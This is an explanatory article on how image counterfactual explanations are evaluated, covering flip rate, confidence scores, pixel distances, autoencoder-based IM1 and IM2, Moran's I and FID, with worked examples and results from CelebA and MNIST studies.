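# How image counterfactual explanations are scored: realism, minimality and validity

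## What an image counterfactual is and what its scores should check

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "smiling" or "not smiling". Nearly all such classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label from millions of learned numbers and give no reasons for it. A counterfactual explanation (a counterfactual, for short) is an edited copy of the picture that makes the classifier change its label. Comparing the copy with the original can show a person what the label depended on. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, imagine a photo booth that rejects a customer's identity photographs. Instead of posing again at random, the customer could look at a version of the photograph that the booth would accept and see what to fix. Older explanation methods such as saliency maps mark the pixels that influenced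 a decision, whereas a counterfactual shows how those pixels would have to change to get a different label.

Many methods now produce such edits, and their developers compare them using numerical scores. The scores should check for what the definition of a counterfactual requires, and that definition did not start with images.

### The definition as a search

Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their example, a bank refused you a loan because your income was £30,000, and would have approved it if your income had been £45,000. Many such statements may be true at once. The ideal one describes the smallest possible change, a requirement they took from the philosophical idea of the "closest possible world".

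With an image, the quantities that can change are the pixel values. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the search as an optimisation problem, which for a chosen target label reads:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \quad \text{and} \quad x' \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, treated as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 49,152 in all. The edited picture is $x'$, and $d(x, x')$ is a distance between the two, such as the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each position). The function $f$ is the explained classifier, the model whose decision the counterfactual is meant to explain, and $y'$ is the target class, the label that the edit should produce. $\mathcal{M}$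 is the set of realistic images. Almost every list of 49,152 numbers looks like static when displayed, and the lists that look like photographs form a thin region that researchers call the data manifold. The counterfactual is the $x'$ nearest to $x$ among all realistic images that the classifier puts in the target class.

Another version replaces membership of $\mathcal{M}$ with a threshold. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) adopts this version from a 2020 paper by Artelt and Hammer and requires that $q_{y'}(x') \geq \varepsilon$, where $q_{y'}$ is the probability distribution of real images of the target class and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. This condition is slightly stricter, since the edited face must be plausible as a smiling face, not just as a face.

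Nobody can solve either version exactly. The classifier is too irregular a function, and no one has a formula for $\mathcal{M}$. In practice, as Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, explain, developers often turn the decision condition into a penalty and minimise a weighted sum:

$$\lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(f(x'), y') + d(x', x)$$

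The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ measures how far the classifier's output is from the target class, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts relative to staying close to the original image. The search can fall short on any of its terms, so the finished edits need checking.

Each part of the formula gives one criterion for that check. Validity ($f(x') = y'$) is whether the decision changed to the target class. Minimality ($d(x, x')$), which many papers call proximity, is whether the edit changed little. Realism, or plausibility ($\mathcal{M}$), is whether the result looks like a real picture.

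Of the three criteria, only validity can be checked with the classifier alone. Minimality requires deciding what counts as a small edit, because an edit can change the whole image slightly or one part of it a lot. Bender and colleagues give the example of a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious". They argue that people learn more from a pronounced change to the mouth than from faint changes to unrelated pixels, even when the faint changes are smaller overall.

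### Adversarial examples

Without the condition on $\mathcal{M}$, the formula describes an adversarial example, an image changed so slightly that people see no difference, although the classifier's answer changes. Computer scientists knew about adversarial examples before they used the formula for explanations. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that would make a network give a picture a label they chose, and they found a barely visible one for every network and every sample they tried. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label assorted photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

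The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial noise of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

Face classifiers have the same weakness, but its extent varies by attribute. In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) trained one network for each of 40 facial attributes and tried to flip each network's classification of 1,000 photographs. In one example, they changed a classification from "young" to "old" with an alteration that they had to magnify fifty times to make visible in print. The better of their two methods succeeded in 16,021 of the 40,000 attempts, and in 23,791 after they trained the networks with a different loss function. Most classifications flipped for "young"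 and "big nose", but none did for "wavy hair" and "wearing necklace". These failures are only limited evidence that those networks are robust, because both methods search along a single direction for each image.

Theory suggests that networks can have this weakness even before training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that in convolutional networks (the standard type for images) with random weights, one step of a gradient search flips the decision with probability at least 0.95. The step's length is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{n}$ for an image $x$ of $n$ numbers. With 49,152 numbers, that is about 1/222 of the image's length, up to a constant. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, and covers only untrained networks.

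An adversarial example changes the decision and stays very close to the original image. It meets the validity and minimality conditions about as well as any image can, but it doesn't help a person understand the decision. Wachter and colleagues called the adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name" and gave two reasons why it fails as an explanation. The first is that the usual distance functions favour small changes to many variables over larger changes to a few. The second is that the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not show a "possible world". They warned that counterfactuals would not reliably explain image classifiers until researchers could better characterise that space.

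Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, found both reasons inadequate. On distance, they cite attacks that alter a single pixel. The change is visible and as sparse as possible, and it often flips the label, but it explains nothing. On possible worlds, they note that adversarial images still fool classifiers after someone prints and photographs them, so such images can exist. In their own account, whether a change explains a decision depends on what the changed feature means to people. A loan applicant understands income but not the brightness of pixel 20,417, so the same computation gives an explanation only when it changes something like income.

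In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) formally distinguishes the two. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual only has to receive a different label from the original. They also differ in how strictly they require the changed input to be as close as possible to the original. Freiesleben also recounts a 2019 argument by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial changes act on patterns that predict the label in the training data but that people do not use. If that is right, invisible noise does in a sense show what the classifier responds to, but people cannot interpret it. The condition on $\mathcal{M}$ would then also be an implicit requirement that a person could see and name the change.

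### What a generative model contributes

Nobody can write $\mathcal{M}$ down, so most methods learn an approximation of it. A generative model is a network trained on many real images to produce new ones like them, and a method that uses such a model to make its edits tends to produce realistic images.

There are three main families of generative model. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code, so a method can edit the code instead of the pixels. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step. According to Oueslati and colleagues, autoencoders tend to blur, GANs are often unstable to train, and diffusion models have become the standard. Flow models, such as the one in *CounterFlow*, are newer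 and learn to transform one image into another along a smooth path.

Diffusion models suit the task because denoising removes the fine, high-frequency patterns that make up most adversarial noise, along with any other noise, but preserves larger changes such as a differently shaped mouth. The resulting images can be more realistic but less minimal, because the model may also change features unrelated to the target. Jeanneret and colleagues observed that denoising can change a person's hairstyle when the target is the smile, and they added a second stage to restore regions that should not have changed.

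### Faces as the test bed

Researchers developed most of the scores on one dataset, CelebA, which Liu, Luo and colleagues introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). It contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, according to the University of Central Florida's *CelebA* page. A professional labelling company marked each photograph for 40 yes-or-no attributes, including "smiling", "young", "wearing hat" and "heavy makeup".

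The usual tasks are to make a smile classifier change its answer or to make an age classifier switch between "young" and "old". Jeanneret and colleagues used both in 2023, on CelebA at 128 by 128 pixels and on the high-resolution CelebA-HQ at 256 by 256. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same tasks and image sizes. Researchers also test on traffic scenes and chest X-rays. Unlike these, face datasets have many labels per picture and several pictures per person, so researchers can score whether an edit changed other attributes or turned the face into someone else's.

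The scores use feature vectors to check these properties by computer. A neural network processes an image in layers, and a feature vector is the list of numbers that one of its late layers produces. It summarises the image in terms useful for the network's task. Training determines which images get similar vectors. For example, Liu and colleagues trained a network on 8,000 people's faces with a penalty on the squared distance between the vectors of any two pictures of the same person, which brings those vectors closer together.

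A common way to compare two feature vectors $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of their position-by-position products, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) measures minimality as the average cosine similarity between the vectors of an image and its counterfactual. The distance $d$ in the formula then measures differences in the features the chosen network has learned to detect, rather than in pixels.

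### Three edits of one photograph

Suppose a smile classifier is given a photograph of a woman with a closed, level mouth and outputs "not smiling". The target class is "smiling", and there are three candidate edits. Edit A adds invisible noise. Edit B reshapes the mouth into a smile and changes nothing else. Edit C replaces the photograph with one of a different person, who is smiling. The classifier classifies all three results as "smiling".

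The Euclidean distances for A, B and C can be compared using rough, assumed changes on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A shifts each of the 49,152 values by 1/255 (one brightness level), B changes 2,400 values around the mouth by 0.2 each, and C changes every value by 0.25.

| Edit | Validity: decision changes | Minimality: little changes | Euclidean distance | Realism: looks like a real picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
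| A: invisible noise | yes | yes | 0.9 | yes to the eye; no if faint pixel patterns count |
| B: changed mouth | yes | yes | 9.8 | yes |
| C: different smiling person | yes | no | 55 | yes |

B is the edit that a person would want, but no single column identifies it. All three edits pass the validity check. Minimality rules out C but ranks A first, because A's distance is less than a tenth of B's. C passes the realism check because it is a real photograph.

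Using the criteria together helps only if the realism test is strict enough to reject edit A, and a test that judges pictures roughly as people do will not reject it. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, found that tiny adversarial changes came out as superior counterfactuals on scores in actual use. They also pointed out that the FID, a widely used realism score that compares whole sets of images, ignores which edit belongs to which original. A generator could therefore score well by repeating the fault of edit C across a whole set, producing good pictures unrelated to the inputs.

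A counterfactual could pass perfect tests of realism, minimality and validity and still mislead the viewer about what the classifier uses. Suppose that the smile classifier responds to raised cheeks, not the mouth. A generative model trained on real faces will tend to raise the cheeks when it adds a smile, because real smiles raise them. The edit changes the classifier's decision, alters little of the image and looks real, but the viewer wrongly concludes that the classifier relies on the mouth.

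Bender and colleagues call the missing property fidelity, meaning that the explanation faithfully describes what the model does. They prefer an ugly counterfactual that shows which features the model uses to a good-looking one that hides them. They add that keeping to realistic images does not guarantee fidelity, because a classifier can have local quirks among realistic images too, and a search for the smallest edit is likely to find them. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) likewise lists faithfulness, meaning consistency with what the classifier has learned about the data, as a property separate from validity, realism and proximity. No term in the formula represents fidelity, and researchers rarely have a known right answer to compare an edit with. The fourth question for any counterfactual is therefore whether the edit shows what the classifier uses, which is what people wanted the explanation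 to tell them.

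## The first scores, from 2017: flip rate, pixel distance and autoencoder error

The earliest scores for image counterfactuals came from work on tabular data, in which every column has a name and a unit. None of them measured fidelity. Researchers turned the two terms of the search in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, prediction error and distance, into separate scores for the finished edit. A third kind of score, introduced in 2019, uses autoencoders to estimate whether an edit looks like a member of its target class.

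### What counts as a flip

The flip rate is the share of attempted counterfactuals that change the explained classifier's decision. For $N$ attempts, with edited images $x'_i$ and target classes $y'_i$, it is

$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x'_i) = y'_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, instead accept a result as soon as the classifier gives any label other than the original. Hvilshøj and colleagues describe their "target-class validity" as the share of edits that reach the target class, but the formula they print counts every change of label. The two counts are the same for a smile classifier, which has only two labels, but they can differ a lot for handwritten digits. If a method tries to turn a 7 into a 3 and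 the classifier reads the result as a 9, the edit succeeds when any change of label counts but fails when it has to reach the target class.

In a third variant, used by Oueslati and colleagues in July 2026, an external classifier checks whether edited faces have the target attribute. Their method, C-VCE, scored 0.9788 for adding smiles, compared with 0.9984 for L-DVCE, an earlier diffusion method. This rate measures how reliably a method adds an attribute to a picture. It shows that a particular model changed its decision only if that model is also the classifier used for scoring.

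The same researchers then tried to add beards to photographs of women, a combination that is rare in CelebA. L-DVCE's flip rate was 0.7483 and C-VCE's was 0.0127. They count the low figure in C-VCE's favour, because L-DVCE reached its higher rate by adding facial hair that looked wrong, while C-VCE held back the edit. That is reasonable for a photo editor but less clearly right for an explanation, since someone who asks what would make a classifier predict "beard" gets back a face without one.

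### How confident the classifier is after the flip

The flip rate gives the same credit to an edit that the classifier assigns to the target class with 51% confidence as to one with 99%. Two later scores use the confidence itself. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiME, the first method to make counterfactuals with a diffusion model, and scored it with a quantity they call BKL:

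$$\text{BKL} = 1 - p(y' \mid x')$$

Here $p(y' \mid x')$ is the probability that the explained classifier gives to the target class. The name BKL refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which is rescaled here to stay within bounds. A BKL of 0 means full confidence in the target class. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) adds the mean absolute difference, the average size of the change in confidence between the original and the edit.

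These scores can separate methods with nearly the same flip rate. In the comparison by Weng and colleagues, DiME flipped 97.2% of smile decisions, and the better version of ACE, the two-stage method from *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, flipped 97.6%. But ACE had a BKL of 0.199 and a mean absolute difference of 0.72, while DiME had a BKL of 0.094 and a mean absolute difference of 0.82. Weng and colleagues say this is because ACE only has to cross the decision boundary, whereas DiME and their own faster version of it keep raising the probability of the target class. The smiles from their version also tended to look stronger.

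A lower BKL is not obviously better. With two classes, the smallest change that flips the label lands just past the boundary, where BKL is close to 0.5, so a very low BKL suggests that the edit went further than it had to. In one experiment with DiME, however, steering the image past the label flip made the classifier more confident without making the edit bigger. Jeanneret and colleagues compared the full method with a version that stopped steering as soon as the label flipped. The full method had a lower BKL (0.076 against 0.350) and a slightly smaller average pixel change (0.0430 against 0.0467).

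### The selection effect

Researchers usually compute all their other scores only on edits that flip the decision, because an edit that leaves the decision unchanged is not a counterfactual, and its small distance from the original means nothing. But this favours methods that succeed only on easy images.

Suppose two methods each attempt 100 photographs. Both flip the same 45 easy ones, with an average distance of 5. Method A fails on the rest, while method B flips 47 more, which need larger edits with an average distance of 12. The published averages would be 5 for A and 8.6 for B. A looks better, although B does just as well on the 45 photographs that both methods flip.

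Something like this happened with DiVE, a 2021 method by Rodríguez and colleagues that edits faces through an autoencoder. DiVE's developers had not reported a flip rate, so Jeanneret and colleagues generated its counterfactuals again and found that it flipped only 44.6% of the smile images. They then let it run for 100 optimisation steps per image, which raised the flip rate to 92.0%, close to DiME's 97.6%. DiVE's other scores got much worse:

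| DiVE | Smile: as published | Smile: 100 steps | Young: as published | Young: 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVA (same person recognised; higher is better) | 97.3 | 73.4 | 98.2 | 52.2 |
| FID (realism; lower is better) | 29.4 | 36.8 | 33.8 | 39.9 |

The FVA is the share of edits that a face-recognition network judges to show the same person as the original. On the "young" task, where the longer run flipped 93.4% of the images, the network recognised the same person in barely half of them. The harder photographs that the longer run brought in are probably not the whole explanation, because the run also gave every edit more time to drift from its original. These figures cannot separate the two effects.

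The tests of DiME's components show more starkly how these scores can mislead without the flip rate. One variant applied the classifier directly to noisy images, which it had not been trained on, and flipped only 19.7% of the images. Those successes scored almost as well as the full method's on realism and pixel distance, with an FID of 50.5 against 50.2 and an average pixel change of 0.0454 against 0.0430. Another variant ran the diffusion model without steering and flipped 8.6% of the images, presumably by accident. Its BKL of 0.265 was better than the 0.350 of the early-stopping version, which had flipped 97.3%.

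Images that are hard to flip also need stronger steering, which can make the results less realistic. DiME starts with weak steering and strengthens it only if the image does not flip. The weakest setting alone flipped 80.1% of images and the strongest 97.7%, but the strongest raised the FID from 22.9 to 25.9.

The FID depends on how many images go into it, so for these tests Jeanneret and colleagues scored the same number of successes for each variant, as many as the least successful variant had, and averaged over ten random draws. The samples can still differ in difficulty, because each comes only from the images that its variant flipped. Comparing the variants only on photographs that all of them flipped would be fairer, but it would leave out the hard cases.

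### Pixel distance

Three distances are in common use. Each starts from the differences between the edited and the original value at every position $k$:

$$L_1 = \sum_k |x'_k - x_k| \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k (x'_k - x_k)^2} \qquad L_\infty = \max_k |x'_k - x_k|$$

$L_1$ adds up the changes, $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the single largest change.

The choice of distance matters with tabular data because the columns have different units. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* illustrates this with a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. A search using squared Euclidean distance for changes that would lower this student's prediction to average returned an impossible grade average of −1.6 and left the exam score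 almost unchanged at 45.9. Grades vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so a change that was large for grades added little to the distance. Wachter and colleagues therefore proposed $L_1$ distance with each column divided by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely that column usually varies. With this distance, the search left the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4. It also tended to change fewer columns, which makes an explanation easier to put into words.

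Pixels all share one range, so they do not need this correction, and Hvilshøj and colleagues left it out for that reason. Their difficulty is that one pixel means very little. The three edits of the smile photograph, with the same assumed changes as before, have these distances:

| Edit | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: invisible noise | 193 | 0.9 | 0.004 |
| B: changed mouth | 480 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
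| C: different smiling person | 12,288 | 55 | 0.25 |

The invisible noise is the smallest edit under the other two distances as well as under $L_2$. Under $L_\infty$, changing the mouth is almost as large an edit as replacing the whole person.

The size of a method's advantage can also depend on which distance is used. C-VCE's edits were 31% smaller than L-DVCE's in $L_1$ but only 9% smaller in $L_2$. Squaring gives more weight to large changes, so this suggests that C-VCE changed less of the picture but made relatively strong changes in the parts it edited. Its developers designed it to confine edits to the relevant regions, an effect that would be hard to see from the $L_2$ figures alone.

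These distances all ignore where the pixels are. If the pixels of the original and the edit were scrambled in the same way, both images would look like static, but every distance between them would stay the same. The distances therefore don't reflect whether a group of changed pixels forms the corner of a mouth. Hvilshøj and colleagues illustrate the problem with two attempts to turn a handwritten 7 into a 9. The sum of $L_1$ and $L_2$ is about ten times smaller for the attempt that still looks like a 7 than for the one that looks like a 9.

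*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) compared human-made counterfactuals, collected in two user studies, with computed ones. The participants made larger, meaningful changes that brought the image closer to a typical member of the other class. This is evidence about which explanations come naturally to people. It does not show that larger edits describe a classifier better, since people redraw a digit based on their own idea of it. The paper also reports that researchers had tested only about 7% of the more than 100 existing counterfactual methods on users.

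### Autoencoder error: IM1 and IM2

Van Looveren and Klaise wanted a score for realism. They argue that a good counterfactual should look like a member of its target class, and that resemblance to the training data in general is too weak a requirement. Their example is a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding bedrooms and changing nothing else raises the valuation above that figure. The altered house is still fairly close to the data as a whole, because only one number has changed, but its floor area is typical of a cheaper house, so it does not resemble the houses worth more than £500,000.

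Their two scores exploit a limitation of autoencoders. An autoencoder that has trained only on 3s is good at rebuilding 3s and worse at rebuilding other digits. Let $AE_{y'}$ be an autoencoder trained on the target class, $AE_y$ one trained on the original class, and $AE$ one trained on all classes. Then

$$\text{IM1} = \frac{\|x' - AE_{y'}(x')\|_2^2}{\|x' - AE_y(x')\|_2^2 + \epsilon} \qquad \text{IM2} = \frac{\|AE_{y'}(x') - AE(x')\|_2^2}{\|x'\|_1 + \epsilon}$$

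where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Lower is better for both.

IM1 is meant to detect edits that still belong to their old class. It compares two reconstruction errors, and a value below 1 means that the target-class autoencoder rebuilds the edit better than the original-class one does. IM2 compares the images rebuilt by the target-class autoencoder and by one trained on the whole dataset. If they are nearly the same, the target class describes the edit about as well as the whole dataset does. A large difference suggests that the edit is not a normal member of the target class. Dividing by $\|x'\|_1$, the summed size of the pixel values, should make classes with more and less ink comparable.

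In one example, a search edited a handwritten 5 until the classifier labelled it a 3, although it still looked like a 5. This edit had an IM1 of 1.81 and an IM2 of 0.15. A version of the search that also pulled the edit towards the target class produced a recognisable 6, with an IM1 of 1.04 and an IM2 of 0.12. Both scores ranked the 6 as the better edit, but the autoencoder trained on 5s still reconstructed it slightly better than the one trained on 6s.

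Van Looveren and Klaise then compared six versions of the search on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, generating 1,500 counterfactuals with each. The plain search had an average IM1 of 1.56. Adding a penalty on images that an autoencoder rebuilds badly reduced it to 1.36. Replacing that penalty with a pull towards a "prototype", the average autoencoder code of the five nearest training images in another class, reduced it to 1.16, and the best version reached 1.10. The plain search made the sparsest edits but had the worst IM1 and IM2.

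These scores may be biased toward the prototype method, because it uses an autoencoder to guide its edits and the scores are computed with other autoencoders. But a separate statistical test also favored the prototype method. Images edited without prototypes were a poor match for the distribution of their supposed new class.

Hvilshøj and colleagues found more specific faults in 2021. Some classes are easier to rebuild than others. When they compared two edits of a handwritten 1 that looked about equally realistic, the one aimed at 7 got an IM1 twice as good as the one aimed at 0, perhaps because a 0 has more white pixels to get wrong. An almost black image got a better IM2 than a readable 8, presumably because an image with so little in it is easy to rebuild. They also cite Schut and colleagues' finding that IM2 fails to identify images from outside the training distribution. On CelebA-HQ,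 neither score separated good edits from bad ones.

IM2 also depends on how researchers scale the pixels. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same MNIST edits on two scales, retraining the autoencoders for each. These are the IM2 scores multiplied by 100:

| Pixel range | Prototype method | Generative method |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 0 to 1 | 1.94 | 1.47 |

The generative method scores better with either range. But if one paper reported the prototype method's 0.53 and another the generative method's 1.47, a reader would wrongly conclude that the prototype method was better. This could happen, because published papers have used both ranges and their IM2 scores differ by about a factor of ten. Hvilshøj and colleagues knew of no public set of trained autoencoders, so each group had to train its own.

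### Five methods and every target class

In *Does Target Class Matter?* (2026), Kareem, Bosman and colleagues tested how these scores behave together. They ran five existing methods on nine networks, six trained on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each of 100 images, they tried to generate a counterfactual for every possible target class, whereas earlier evaluations had often used a single target.

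Alibi-CF is a pixel search modelled roughly on the one from 2017, and Alibi-Proto-CF is Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method. Both come from the Alibi software library. The other three, Min-Edit, C-Min-Edit and PIECE, search for an edit among the images a GAN can produce. PIECE concentrates on features of the original that would be unusual in the target class. Each cell below gives the MNIST average, then the CIFAR-10 average. The columns from IM1 onwards cover only the edits that reached their target.

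| Method | Success over all targets | At least one target reached | IM1 (lower is better) | IM2 (lower is better) | Moran's I (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 69% / 99% | 99% / 100% | 3.31 / 1.05 | 0.109 / 0.0017 | 0.69 / 0.86 |
| Min-Edit | 62% / 98% | 98% / 100% | 3.46 / 1.05 | 0.108 / 0.0017 | 0.70 / 0.86 |
| PIECE | 27% / 75% | 79% / 99% | 3.03 / 1.04 | 0.088 / 0.0016 | 0.70 / 0.87 |
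| Alibi-CF | 61% / 92% | 77% / 100% | 1.60 / 1.08 | 0.111 / 0.0008 | 0.68 / 0.82 |
| Alibi-Proto-CF | 67% / 66% | 100% / 100% | 1.08 / 1.02 | 0.253 / 0.0040 | 0.50 / 0.50 |

The first two columns show how much the choice of target affects the flip rate. Alibi-Proto-CF reached at least one other class for every image but only about two thirds of the classes that the researchers asked for. A study that accepted any other class as the target could truthfully report a flip rate of 100%. Some class changes are also much easier than others. On MNIST, PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts and a 5 into a 6 in 55%, but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. The flip rate in an evaluation with one target per image therefore depends partly on which targets the researchers picked.

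Kareem and colleagues also counted a search that ran out of time as a failure. When the two Alibi methods did finish, their edits almost always had the right label, so leaving out the timeouts would have raised their success rate on MNIST from about two thirds to nearly 100%. PIECE's success rate for turning a 4 into a 9 would have risen from 57% to 78%. Other failures came from settings that restricted the search too tightly and from bugs in the published code. The comparison between methods is also not perfectly controlled, because the Alibi methods and the GAN-based ones needed different software. Most of the networks therefore had to be trained twice, and in one case the accuracy of the two copies differed by about five percentage points.

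IM1 and IM2 rank the methods differently. Alibi-Proto-CF has the best IM1 score but the worst IM2 score on both datasets. The best IM2 score goes to PIECE on MNIST and Alibi-CF on CIFAR-10. Min-Edit's IM1 on MNIST has a mean of 3.46 and a standard deviation of 10.35, so a few extreme images probably account for much of the mean. On CIFAR-10, the five mean IM1 scores all lie between 1.02 and 1.08, too close to separate the methods.

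Kareem and colleagues proposed an additional check that needs no trained network. Moran's I, a statistic from 1948 that geographers use on maps, measures whether neighbouring places have similar values:

$$I = \frac{n}{W} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}(x_i - \bar{x})(x_j - \bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

$n$ is the number of pixels, $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average pixel value. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if pixels $i$ and $j$ touch, including at the corners, and 0 otherwise. $W$ is the sum of the weights. If bright pixels tend to be next to bright ones and dark pixels next to dark ones, most of the products are positive and $I$ approaches 1. In random static, the products cancel out and $I$ is close to 0.

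Unlike the pixel distances, Moran's I depends on how the pixels are arranged. In one example, an original 7 scored 0.723. Three attempts to turn it into a 3 scored between 0.685 and 0.728, but Alibi-Proto-CF's attempt scored 0.451, mainly because of a checkerboard pattern in one corner. Kareem and colleagues suggest using the statistic to filter out edits with this kind of broken structure. It is less useful for finding faint adversarial noise, which barely alters the pattern of light and dark. Alibi-CF makes by far the smallest edits on MNIST, with an average $L_2$ of 5.4 against 15 or more for the others, and its Moran's I is about the same as that of the GAN-based methods. A smooth but meaningless smudge would also score well.

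Finally, Kareem and colleagues checked whether the realism scores agree on individual edits. They compared IM1 and Moran's I with a score based on an edit's average structural similarity to real images of the target class. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores rank the edits identically, −1 when the rankings are exactly opposite and 0 when they are unrelated. Realistic edits should have low IM1 and high similarity, so agreement between these scores would give a correlation near −1. It was 0.014 across 22,877 MNIST edits and −0.066 across 12,353 CIFAR-10 edits. For Moran's I, agreement would give a correlation near 1, but it was 0.262 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10. Even that weak agreement seemed to come mostly from Alibi-Proto-CF, whose edits stood apart from the rest. Kareem and colleagues conclude that no single realism score is enough and that human judgement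 may be essential. They had not yet collected human ratings, so their results show that the scores measure different things but not which score best matches what people find realistic.

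## Realism: FID since 2020 and the split version of 2023

IM1 and IM2 need a trained autoencoder for every class. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) points out that this would be hard for ImageNet, a photo dataset with 1,000 classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) avoids the problem by using the same public network for every dataset. Since 2020 it has become the usual realism score for image counterfactuals.

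### How FID compares two sets of images

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* to measure how closely a GAN's output resembles real photographs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Feed every image from both sets to Inception-v3, a network that learned to classify ImageNet photographs.
2. Ignore the label it predicts and keep the output of its last pooling layer, a feature vector of 2,048 numbers.
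3. For each set, compute the mean of every feature and the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
4. Compute the distance between the two sets of statistics.

With means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$, the formula is

$$\text{FID} = \|m_1 - m_2\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1 C_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. This is the squared Fréchet distance between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with those means and covariances. Lower is better, and a set compared with itself gets 0. Two sets that differ in other ways can also get 0, because the formula uses only means and covariances.

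The formula is easier to read with a single feature. The covariance matrices then shrink to the variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$, the root of their product is $s_1 s_2$, and the trace term becomes $s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 s_1 s_2$. So

$$\text{FID} = (m_1 - m_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2$$

If the feature has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 in the real images, and mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1 in the generated ones, the FID is (0.5 − 0.6)² + (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The second term raises the FID when the generated faces are right on average but too similar to each other.

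To test FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged CelebA photographs by increasing amounts. They added two kinds of noise, blurred the pictures, swirled them, covered parts with black rectangles, and replaced some faces with ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with every kind of damage, while the Inception Score, an older measure that does not use the real images, sometimes stayed flat or improved. They describe this as consistency with human judgement, but they did not ask people to rate the images.

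### From image generators to counterfactuals

Singla and colleagues brought FID to counterfactuals in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (2020), which uses a GAN to make a series of images with a rising probability of the target class. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021), the paper that introduced DiVE, followed the same procedure on CelebA. These are its FIDs over all successful counterfactuals:

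| Method | Smile | Young |
|---|---|---|
| xGEM, a 2018 method | 106.3 | 117.9 |
| Progressive Exaggeration | 35.8 | 53.4 |
| DiVE, trained to match pixels only | 55.9 | 47.7 |
| DiVE | 29.4 | 33.8 |

The last two rows differ in how DiVE's autoencoder was trained to rebuild images. The full version uses a perceptual loss, which compares the features of the original and rebuilt images as well as their pixels. The improvement from 55.9 to 29.4 suggests that FID responds to image quality, but the DiVE paper lists FID as a measure of proximity, not realism. Both readings are possible because FID was computed between the edited faces and the photographs they were made from.

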